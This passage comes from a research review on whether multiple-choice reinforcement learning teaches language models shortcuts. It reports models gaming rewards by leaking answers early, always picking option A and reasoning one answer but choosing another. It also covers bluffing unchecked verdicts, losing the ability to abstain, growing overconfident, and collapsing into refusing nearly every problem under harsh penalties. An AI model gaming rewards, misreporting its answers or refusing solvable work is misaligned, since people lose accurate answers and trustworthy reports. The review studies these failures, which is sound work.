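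Lyu took four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and scored their responses with answer-extraction programs from public code. The clear gains from training that these programs reported averaged 22.5 points. When scored with a program that accepted an answer in the box or in the text, the same responses showed a gain of only 4.0 points. Language models that read the responses independently gave a similar result. But for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, so Lyu's result can't be used to correct the scores of every model.

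Guo and colleagues also attribute most of the benefit of matching the number of options in training and testing to format. Format could similarly lower a model's score on a free-form test if the model has learned to end its answers with a letter. Rereading its stored responses is an easy way to check for this before attributing the lower score to a shortcut.

### What shortcuts appear during training?

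*Med-RLVR* (2025) describes in detail how a model's behavior changes during multiple-choice training. The study used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on MedQA questions. The model had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its chosen letter between another.

They describe six stages. At first the model wrote short, disorganized responses that ignored the required format. It then followed the format but became wordy, and later gave concise responses with clear reasoning. After that, it began to give away the answer in the reasoning section. In another late stage, it moved its step-by-step reasoning outside that section.

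These behaviors differ in how much they resemble a shortcut. In an example from a later study, a model answers a question about a man with itchy eyes by stating only that ketotifen eye drops are the most appropriate treatment, then picking the right letter. The model may have guessed, or it may have learned the treatment and earn no extra reward for explaining it. By contrast, putting the reasoning in the wrong place breaks an instruction but doesn't skip any reasoning.

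The format may have little to do with either behavior. A reward that checks only the final answer doesn't reward a model for explaining its reasoning, whether or not the question has options. Weak distractors can shorten responses, as in the curation experiments, but so can free-form questions with easily guessed answers. *Med-RLVR* has no free-form run for comparison. Its model also scored about eight points higher than a supervised model on health questions from MMLU-Pro, so it learned something that transferred to new questions, though these were also multiple choice.

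### Can penalties remove the shortcuts?

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, designed a reward to discourage both of these behaviors:

total reward = answer reward − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The answer reward is 1 for a correct letter, 0 for a wrong letter, and −1 if both the letter and the format are wrong. The early-answer penalty uses a small language model to measure how similar the reasoning section is to phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity score passes a threshold, that score becomes the penalty. The structure penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

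These penalties reduce the reward for giving away the answer but don't eliminate it. With a similarity of 0.7, a correct answer in the right tags would still earn 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, while careful reasoning that led to a wrong answer would earn 0.

The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two sets. The table gives the share of responses that broke the rules:

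| Model | Test | Before training | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MedQA | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU-Pro health | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MedQA | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU-Pro health | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen without lowering its accuracy. Llama's results are less convincing. Its rate on the MMLU-Pro questions rose by four percentage points, or eight responses, with the penalties, which could easily be chance. Its accuracy on those questions was 15% with the penalties and 20% without them.

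Models may behave this way before multiple-choice training, so a high rate afterward doesn't establish that the training caused it. Qwen broke the rules less often after training, even without penalties. Llama broke them more often on MedQA, but on MMLU-Pro its rate was already 30% before training.

The measurement is also biased because Bin Tarek and Beheshti counted violations with the same similarity and length rules that set the penalties. A model could learn to avoid the telltale phrases and still do no reasoning. Independent checks did not settle whether this happened. When GPT-4o and a medical model rated Llama's responses for reward hacking, their ratings had a correlation of zero for the version trained with penalties and −0.12 for the version trained without them. People in a survey preferred the penalized model's responses to those of Llama before this training, so the survey can't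 separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rest of the training.

### Did AlphaMed lose an ability or learn a bad habit?

AlphaMed shows how badly a model can do on free-form questions after training on multiple choice. Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested it, tried a different prompt, and then trained it further in each format. The model started out as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they also trained on AlphaMed's multiple-choice data themselves:

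| Model | With options | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.4% | 43.2% |
| AlphaMed | 40.5% | 9.5% |
| AlphaMed, prompted to reason first | 37.5% | 24.5% |
| AlphaMed after more multiple-choice training | 42.0% | 18.6% |
| AlphaMed after free-form training | 41.7% | 38.4% |
| Their own multiple-choice run from Qwen | 39.3% | 46.3% |

AlphaMed scored almost 34 points lower than Qwen on free-form questions. Prompting it to reason before answering recovered 15 of those points. The same prompt raised the original Qwen's score by only 0.2 points, so the prompt doesn't help every model this much. AlphaMed evidently still had much of the knowledge it needed but did not use it under the ordinary prompt.

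Reinforcement learning on free-form questions brought AlphaMed's free-form score to within five points of Qwen's and did not harm its multiple-choice accuracy. The loss was largely reversible, though reversing it took two passes through 14,382 questions. Further multiple-choice training also doubled the free-form score, so some of the recovery may have come from the new training setup rather than the question format. That setup asked for reasoning first and rewarded correctly formatted responses. However, AlphaMed's accuracy when asked for a ranked list fell from 19.3% to 3.6%.

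The last row of the table is the strongest reason not to blame multiple choice alone. The researchers' own run used the same questions and starting model as AlphaMed, but its free-form score went up. They point out that AlphaMed trained for about twice as many steps and that their own reward included a format component. Neither difference explains the loss by itself. The free-form score was 45.1% when they doubled the training and 46.2% when they removed the format reward. They don't report a run with both changes.

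It is also unclear what AlphaMed was doing wrong. It wrote an average of 216 tokens on free-form questions, compared with 167 in the successful run, so it hadn't stopped writing out responses. It might have ended its responses with a letter, or named a vague diagnosis that the judge rejected. Taveekitworachai and colleagues did not analyze the reasoning in detail. Their results fit a loss of skill or of familiarity with a format better than a lasting habit of taking shortcuts, but they did not measure how often the model took shortcuts before or after its recovery.

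After the same list training, AlphaMed's lists averaged only 4.8 items, while four other models averaged more than 770. One of the four, m1, is another medical model built on the same Qwen model as AlphaMed. The researchers suggest that AlphaMed's earlier multiple-choice training made the list training more stable, which might mean that multiple-choice training protects against later shortcuts. But Qwen itself averaged 5.9 items after the list training, without any multiple-choice stage. The supervised training that produced m1 is at least as likely to explain why it differed from AlphaMed.

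### What happens if the correct answer is always A?

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) give the clearest example of a lasting habit in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 GSM8K word problems into four-option questions, then trained one copy of each model with the correct answer always at A and another with the options shuffled. The reward was accurate in both versions, but in the first a model could earn it by always choosing A.

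Ten models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters were trained, then tested on 135 new problems with shuffled options. Many of the models learned the shortcut. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 31% after biased training and chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems despite training with the same reward.

Some models still worked out the right number but then chose A. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B had to find the difference between the prices of two juice boxes. It calculated $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, and answered A. The researchers call this reasoning-answer decoupling. In biased versions of this model, a program that compared the last number in the reasoning with the answer key found decoupling in 19% of responses, while a language-model judge found it in 66%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures were 6% or lower after training with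 shuffled options.

To see whether the preference for A would last, Mishra and colleagues trained the biased models for another 200 steps on shuffled options. They also tried two kinds of question that had not appeared in training. One was a set of 50 MMLU questions from five subjects. The other was a request for career advice, with killing people for money as option A and honest work as option B. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the most susceptible models:

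| Measure | Shuffled options | Always A | Always A, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right number but wrong letter, math | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Chose A, MMLU | 27% | 77% | About 84% in two runs |
| Chose killing for money, listed as A | 4% | 84% | 70% |

When the researchers moved killing for money to option B, the model never chose it. So the model had learned to favor a position strongly enough to override the content of the options, and had not come to favor the harmful career.

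This preference fits much of the definition of a lasting habit, since it appeared in unrelated subjects and survived further training. The retraining reduced it less on the MMLU questions than the math results alone would have suggested. Retraining worked better on other models, and in Qwen2.5-3B both measures of decoupling fell below 1%.

There are two reasons not to generalize this result to ordinary multiple-choice training. First, copies trained on the same multiple-choice questions with shuffled options generally did not develop the preference, so the format alone was not enough to cause it. Second, every test had an option A. A habit of choosing A can't appear on questions without options, and the experiment did not test whether the biased models had also become more willing to guess or skip steps on free-form questions.

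The training schedule may have strengthened the preference. In training, the models first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. In the first two stages they had to choose before writing any reasoning, which encouraged them to rely on an option's position. The MMLU test is also small, and the career question is a single prompt repeated 50 times.

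### How can a shortcut spread from one question to another?

A language model uses the same weights for every question, so training it on one question also affects its answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* how this can either spread a shortcut or suppress it.

Consider a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on a share u of the questions, and suppose the model's average pass rate is V. Using the simple advantage of reward minus average, a response with this answer has an advantage of 1 − V on the questions that accept it and −V on the others. If the model gives the answer equally often everywhere and its weights connect all the questions equally, the average push on the answer is proportional to

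u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

The shared weights therefore make the answer more likely if the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the model's answers in general, and less likely otherwise. As the model improves and V rises, the effect can change from positive to negative.

The same arithmetic roughly explains the experiment with option A. Always choosing A earned reward on every biased training question, so u was 1 and the push stayed positive until the model was earning reward every time. With shuffled options, u for always choosing A is about 0.25, and the push turns negative once the model gets more than a quarter of the questions right. Elimination that works on 80% of questions would become more common until the pass rate reached 80%. The comparison is loose, because Li and colleagues studied a fixed wrong answer, while elimination leads to different answers on different questions.

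The researchers tested their explanation on a tiny network that learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's overall error rate constant. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, but averaged 16% when all 64 shared one.

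The ten runs behind that 16% varied widely, and five ended below the starting rate. The effect was much clearer with GRPO. Using the same wrong answer for every problem raised the share by 66 percentage points, while using wrong answers unique to each problem lowered it by 10 points.

To check that shared weights were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems that shared a wrong answer then made almost no difference. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the separate copies ended with 96% accuracy.

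Another experiment compared two ways of repairing a verifier that accepted two wrong answers for each problem, one shared across problems and one unique to each. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy after training, while removing the same number of unique errors led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. This suggests that when checking a multiple-choice dataset, a pattern across the whole answer key, such as too many correct answers at A, may deserve attention before an equal number of scattered mistakes.

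The experiment has limits as an explanation of lasting habits. The researchers planted the wrong answers before reinforcement learning, so the network did not have to discover them. At the highest learning rates, even the unique wrong answers became more common. The results show how a shortcut spreads among questions that earn reward, but all 64 problems were used in training, so the experiment did not test whether the shortcut would spread to a new kind of task.

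### Has anyone tested for shortcuts outside question answering?

No published study appears to have trained one model on multiple-choice questions and another on the same questions in free form, then looked for shortcuts outside question answering. Such a study might check whether the model trained on multiple choice was more likely to write a program that handles only the test cases. The experiments with rewritten questions used the most similar training, but Liu and colleagues tested their models only on visual and text questions, and Taveekitworachai and colleagues only on medical ones.

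Zhang and colleagues trained models on pairs of responses, mostly as two-option questions, and the models improved on other tasks, including creative writing and following instructions. This is some evidence that such training doesn't broadly damage a model's abilities. They also report that early runs on two-option questions alone substantially improved reasoning on open-ended tasks, although the responses became very short.

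The short responses may be a bad habit, but Zhang and colleagues measured their lengths during training, so the plot doesn't show that the model would also be too brief on other tasks, such as writing a story. Their final method included open-ended prompts from the start, so its results can't show whether the short responses would have lasted if those prompts had been added later.

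## Does the format teach a model to answer when it does not know?

Training might also teach a model to give an answer when "I don't know" would be more honest. The usual reward encourages this in every format, because a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0. Listed options strengthen the incentive, since even a model that knows nothing has a fair chance of guessing right. Several groups have found that models trained with right-or-wrong rewards become overconfident or stop declining questions. But most of these groups trained on free-form questions, so their results don't show what effect the options have.

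### When does it pay to say "I don't know"?

If training gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this grading, so developers who want high scores also have an incentive to favor guessing over abstaining.

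If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" b, then answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds b. On a free-form question that chance can be close to zero, so even a small b favors abstaining. On a question with k options, the chance is at least about 1/k, because a blind guess is right that often. With four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average, so a reward of 0.2 for abstaining never makes it the better choice. A reward of 0.3 makes abstaining better than a blind guess, but a model that can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance of being right and still does better by guessing.

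Exams often penalize wrong answers instead. If a wrong answer costs x, a blind guess among k options earns on average

1/k − x(k − 1)/k

This is zero when x = 1/(k − 1). With four options, that is the third of a point that students lost in the Navarra exams. With ten options the penalty is a ninth of a point, and with two it is a full point. The penalty cancels the expected gain only for blind guessing, so a student who can rule out one of four options still gains an average of 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of a point per guess.

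Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty that can demand more certainty. The instructions state a confidence target t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above t. (They list a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) The table compares a blind guess with abstaining under several schemes:

| Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above | Blind guess, four options | Blind guess, 1,000 possible answers |
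|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Better | Slightly better |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 20% | Better | Worse |
| 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 25% | Equal | Worse |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 30% | Worse | Worse |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% | Worse | Worse |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% | Worse | Worse |

*TIAR* (2026) criticizes the fixed 50% threshold in the fifth row and derives a reward for abstaining that rises as the model fails more of its own attempts at a question. If the question were multiple-choice, lucky guesses would make it look easier than it is and lower that reward.

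### What if one answer needs no proof?

These thresholds identify the choice with the higher average reward, but training doesn't always lead a model to make that choice. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when it does. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer CORRECT, or answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. The reward is b for CORRECT, which isn't checked, and r for BUGGY if a checker accepts the counterexample. On a buggy function, the model can therefore always get b by bluffing with CORRECT, but it gets r for the honest answer only if its counterexample works.

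Their main task has the same structure but uses Datalog, a simple logic language. The model decides whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. It earns b for claiming that the goal follows, even without a valid proof. It earns r for claiming that the goal does not follow only if it lists everything that does.

If a model's counterexamples work with probability p, honesty earns pr on average and bluffing earns b. Honesty should therefore survive when pr/b is above 1. With p = 0.6, r = 1 and b = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2. Raising b to 0.7 lowers it to 0.86, and bluffing pays better. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a fuller condition for a single training step to make the model more honest:

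p̃r/b > 1 + κ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Reward for the honest verdict with an accepted certificate, such as a working counterexample |
| b | Reward for the verdict that nobody checks |
| p̃ | Success rate of the model's certificates, weighted towards questions on which it still gives both verdicts |
| κ | Pull from questions on which the unchecked verdict is right, such as correct programs |

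The pull κ arises because the model uses the same weights to judge correct and buggy programs, so learning to call correct programs CORRECT also makes it more likely to call buggy ones CORRECT. Its value is κ = sW_o c/(W_t b). W_o and W_t measure how undecided the model still is on correct and buggy programs, respectively, and c is how much more reward the right verdict gets on correct programs. The coupling s measures how strongly an update on one kind of program changes the verdict on the other.

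Both p̃ and κ change during training. As the model settles on correct programs, κ shrinks, so in a run just above the threshold the model can start to bluff more before it recovers. Meanwhile, p̃ rises because the checker rewards only counterexamples that work, so in a run slightly below the threshold the model can still end up honest if its counterexamples improve before bluffs replace them.

To test this, the researchers replaced the checker with one that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's initial success rate. They compared nine pairs of runs that started below the threshold. In all nine runs with random rewards, the model gave the honest verdict at most 20% of the time when it was called for. With the original checker, the model did so at least 60% of the time in five of the nine runs.

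They tested the simple threshold of 1 in seven conditions, including math problems from GSM8K with a reward for abstaining. The last two columns give the ratios pr/b nearest the threshold at which every run with a checker collapsed or survived:

| Condition | Starting p | Collapsed at | Survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two-level proofs, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
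| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs, after extra training | 0.77 | No collapse | 1.07 |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Python, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention on GSM8K | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. Many of the figures come from a single run, and the Python results leave a wide gap because runs at 1.25 were still recovering when training stopped.

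In the GSM8K condition, a collapsed model answers "I don't know" to nearly every problem, because that is the safe choice. Before training, the model solved about 70% of the problems correctly. The ratios in the table correspond to penalties of about 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The model kept attempting problems under the smaller penalty but collapsed under the larger one. It would probably have earned more by answering the easy problems if it could tell them from the hard ones. Severe penalties can therefore make an overconfident model stop answering almost entirely, at least if the model is small.

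Rewarding the honest verdict, BUGGY, too heavily also caused failures, because the models began giving it to correct programs. At a ratio of 3, the two code models flagged 93% and 87% of buggy programs, but the share of correct programs that they called correct fell from 80% and 74% before training to 45% and 52%. At a ratio of 2, they called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct.

The collapsed Datalog models' internal activations still distinguished the two verdicts, even though their answers did not. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations before training, and after training it still ranked the two kinds of goal correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

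Choosing between CORRECT and BUGGY is a two-option question. Requiring a counterexample adds a free-form part that the model has to produce itself and a program can check. Similarly, in the baker question, the model could earn the reward for answering "false" to the statement "33 rolls are left" only if it also gave the correct number, 27.

These experiments don't test whether the condition holds for ordinary multiple-choice data, so applying it there is an inference. An ordinary answer key checks every letter, so no letter guarantees reward. The closest thing to a bluff is a letter chosen by elimination, and the condition then becomes the earlier comparison of how often elimination and derivation succeed. Elimination would earn reward less often if the model also had to supply part of the derivation.

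### How can a penalty get lost in training?

Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This matters because the division can keep the size of a penalty from affecting training, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Under GRPO, a mild penalty for wrong answers and a severe one can have the same effect. If a group of eight responses has four wrong answers and four abstentions, a penalty of 1/3 gives rewards of −1/3 and 0, and a penalty of 9 gives rewards of −9 and 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases. Without the division, they would be ±1/6 with the smaller penalty and ±4.5 with the larger one. Under GRPO, the size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions,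 and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

An earlier method put a confidence target in each prompt and varied the penalty to match, but the target had no effect on the model's behavior. He and colleagues reproduced that failure, then removed the division. Because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, they also scaled down the rewards for high targets as training went on.

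Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 30,000 questions from a math set and from HotpotQA. As the accuracy target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. It did much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, where it was right less than 5% of the time when it had to answer, its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average.

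No penalty can teach a model to abstain if it never abstains in training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that if every response in a group is an answer, changing the abstention threshold in its reward shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group's mean reward removes the shift.

### Does right-or-wrong reward make models overconfident?

The clearest evidence comes from unanswerable questions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition math problems with a reward of 1 or 0, then gave them problems with missing or contradictory information. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Refusal rates dropped sharply during training, in some cases by more than 80%. Afterwards, no model refused more than 16% of the questions in any of three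 test sets. One of those sets contained factual questions, so the loss spread beyond mathematics, which is one sign of a lasting habit.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding refusal on those largely prevented the loss in the three larger models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% to 99% of unanswerable questions. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed on the math sets. The change in training also lowered accuracy on AMC23 by 3 to 10 points. The models still received no reward for answering "I don't know" to a solvable problem, so they learned to refuse when a problem lacked information, but not when it was too hard for them.

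In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in finished models. On 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer, reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average.

Calibration is harder to interpret because the result depends on the measure. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model whose confidence is always 60% and that is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

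Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on free-form math. Its average confidence on AIME 2024 problems, measured from the probability it assigned to its own text, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Over five tests, the calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372, as its accuracy rose by 11 points, closer to the confidence it was already stating. But AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so its stated confidence became almost useless for picking out mistakes.

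The training algorithm may be partly responsible. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random outcomes and found that, with the same reward, GRPO made them overconfident while PPO and another algorithm, RLOO, left them well calibrated. The researchers traced the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. GRPO can't explain all the evidence, since Shi and colleagues used PPO and their models still stopped refusing.

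Two studies measured confidence on multiple-choice questions, though neither isolates the effect of training on them. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on four-option questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models more than 15,000 MMLU questions, asking once for the answer letter immediately and once for reasoning before the letter. They used the probability of the chosen letter as the measure of confidence.

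Reasoning before answering raised confidence in every model, and raised it more when the answer was wrong. Calibration error increased in five of the seven models, for example from 0.11 to 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B, but fell slightly in GPT-4o. On questions where a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning, calibration error increased in all seven. Fu and colleagues changed the prompt and did not train the models, so their results are not evidence about rewards. The results may also reflect how confidence was measured more than the models themselves. Once a model has argued for C in its reasoning, C is the obvious letter to write next, so its probability partly reflects agreement with the model's own text.

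Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. They attribute this to habits such as trying alternatives and backtracking. The paired models differ in more than the reward used to train them, so reasoning could improve a model's judgment of its own answers even if right-or-wrong rewards push its confidence up.

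### What happens when the reward scores confidence?

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and used this reward:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while the same answer with 10% confidence scores −0.01. If the true chance of being right is p, the best confidence to state is p, which scores p² on average, so more accurate answers still score higher. On a four-option question, a blind guess still scores 0.0625 on average if the model states 25% confidence, but −0.36 if it states 90%.

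They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer them, then tested it on these questions and on six other datasets:

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
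| With confidence score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward improved calibration on the kind of question the model had trained on, where its accuracy rose a lot. On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse. Training on math gave the same pattern. The confidence reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it on the other tests to 0.21, which is still large.

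Prompting alone helped much less. When the researchers asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyze its uncertainty, its HotpotQA error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

Ma and colleagues found that this reward can reduce accuracy. A model trained with it scored 32.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for one trained with ordinary GRPO, when both had to state their confidence. The difference across all five tests was only 0.9 points, so the loss may be specific to hard problems or partly due to chance. Their own method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the words that state the confidence. It reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 57.4% and 0.372 for ordinary GRPO.

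A model can have a low calibration error and still be poor at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked three such methods, including those of Damani and Ma, and found that calibration error improved during training while AUROC, which measures this separation, declined. The models tried few different confidence values for each question, so the reward had little variation to act on. Supervised training on confidence before reinforcement learning doubled the number of values and improved both measures.

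### Has anyone isolated the effect of the options?

No published study appears to have trained a model on the same questions with and without options, then measured its calibration or willingness to abstain. Models lost both after free-form training too, which suggests that right-or-wrong reward is a cause, but whether options add to the effect is unknown.

Multiple-choice questions might teach a model to answer when it does not know. Suppose a question is far beyond the model, and two of eight responses are "I don't know" while the other six are guesses. In free form, all eight usually score 0, so the group produces no update and abstaining is not penalized. With four options, the guesses score 0.25 on average, so the update tends to make abstaining less likely. This is an inference from how GRPO works, and Shi and colleagues' results show that models can stop abstaining even without this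 effect of options.

The nearest thing to a comparison is Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained small models on four-option medical questions and on free-form MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount a for "I don't know". Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. These are the abstention rates of Granite-3.3-2B:

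| Training before reinforcement learning | a | Answering pays above | Medical, four options | MATH, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 0% |
| 30% of answers changed to "I don't know" at random | −0.5 | 25% | 3% | 39% |
| Answers the model got wrong changed to "I don't know" | −0.5 | 25% | 4% | 44.4% |
| Answers the model got wrong changed to "I don't know" | −0.25 | 37.5% | 8% | 81.2% |
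| Answers the model got wrong changed to "I don't know" | 0 | 50% | 7% | 96.1% |

The two rows with a = −0.5 fit the argument about blind guesses. The threshold there is 25%, so a model with four options never gains by abstaining, while a model with no hope of solving a MATH problem does. But the gap is widest at a = 0, where a blind guess scores worse than abstaining in both formats. Something else must explain most of the gap, and the two sets also differ in subject, prompts and format rewards. The tests had only about 100 questions each.

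The first row suggests the opposite. On the medical questions, Jha and colleagues listed "I don't know" as a fifth option, and the untrained model chose it 6.6% of the time. On MATH, the model had to write the phrase itself and did so in 0.03% of responses. If these rates were the same for every question, a group of eight responses would contain at least one abstention 42% of the time on the medical questions and 0.2% of the time on MATH. Listing the option may therefore make abstaining easier to learn, even though finished models often fail to choose "none of the above" when it is correct.

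How often a model abstains depends on the model as well as the format. With a = 0 and no earlier training in abstention, Granite abstained on 78% of the medical questions and Qwen-3-4B on 16%. Before training, Granite answered fewer than half of these questions correctly, so if it couldn't distinguish the questions it would get right from the rest, it would earn the most reward by abstaining on all of them. Qwen answered about two thirds correctly before training, so answering earned more reward on average than abstaining.
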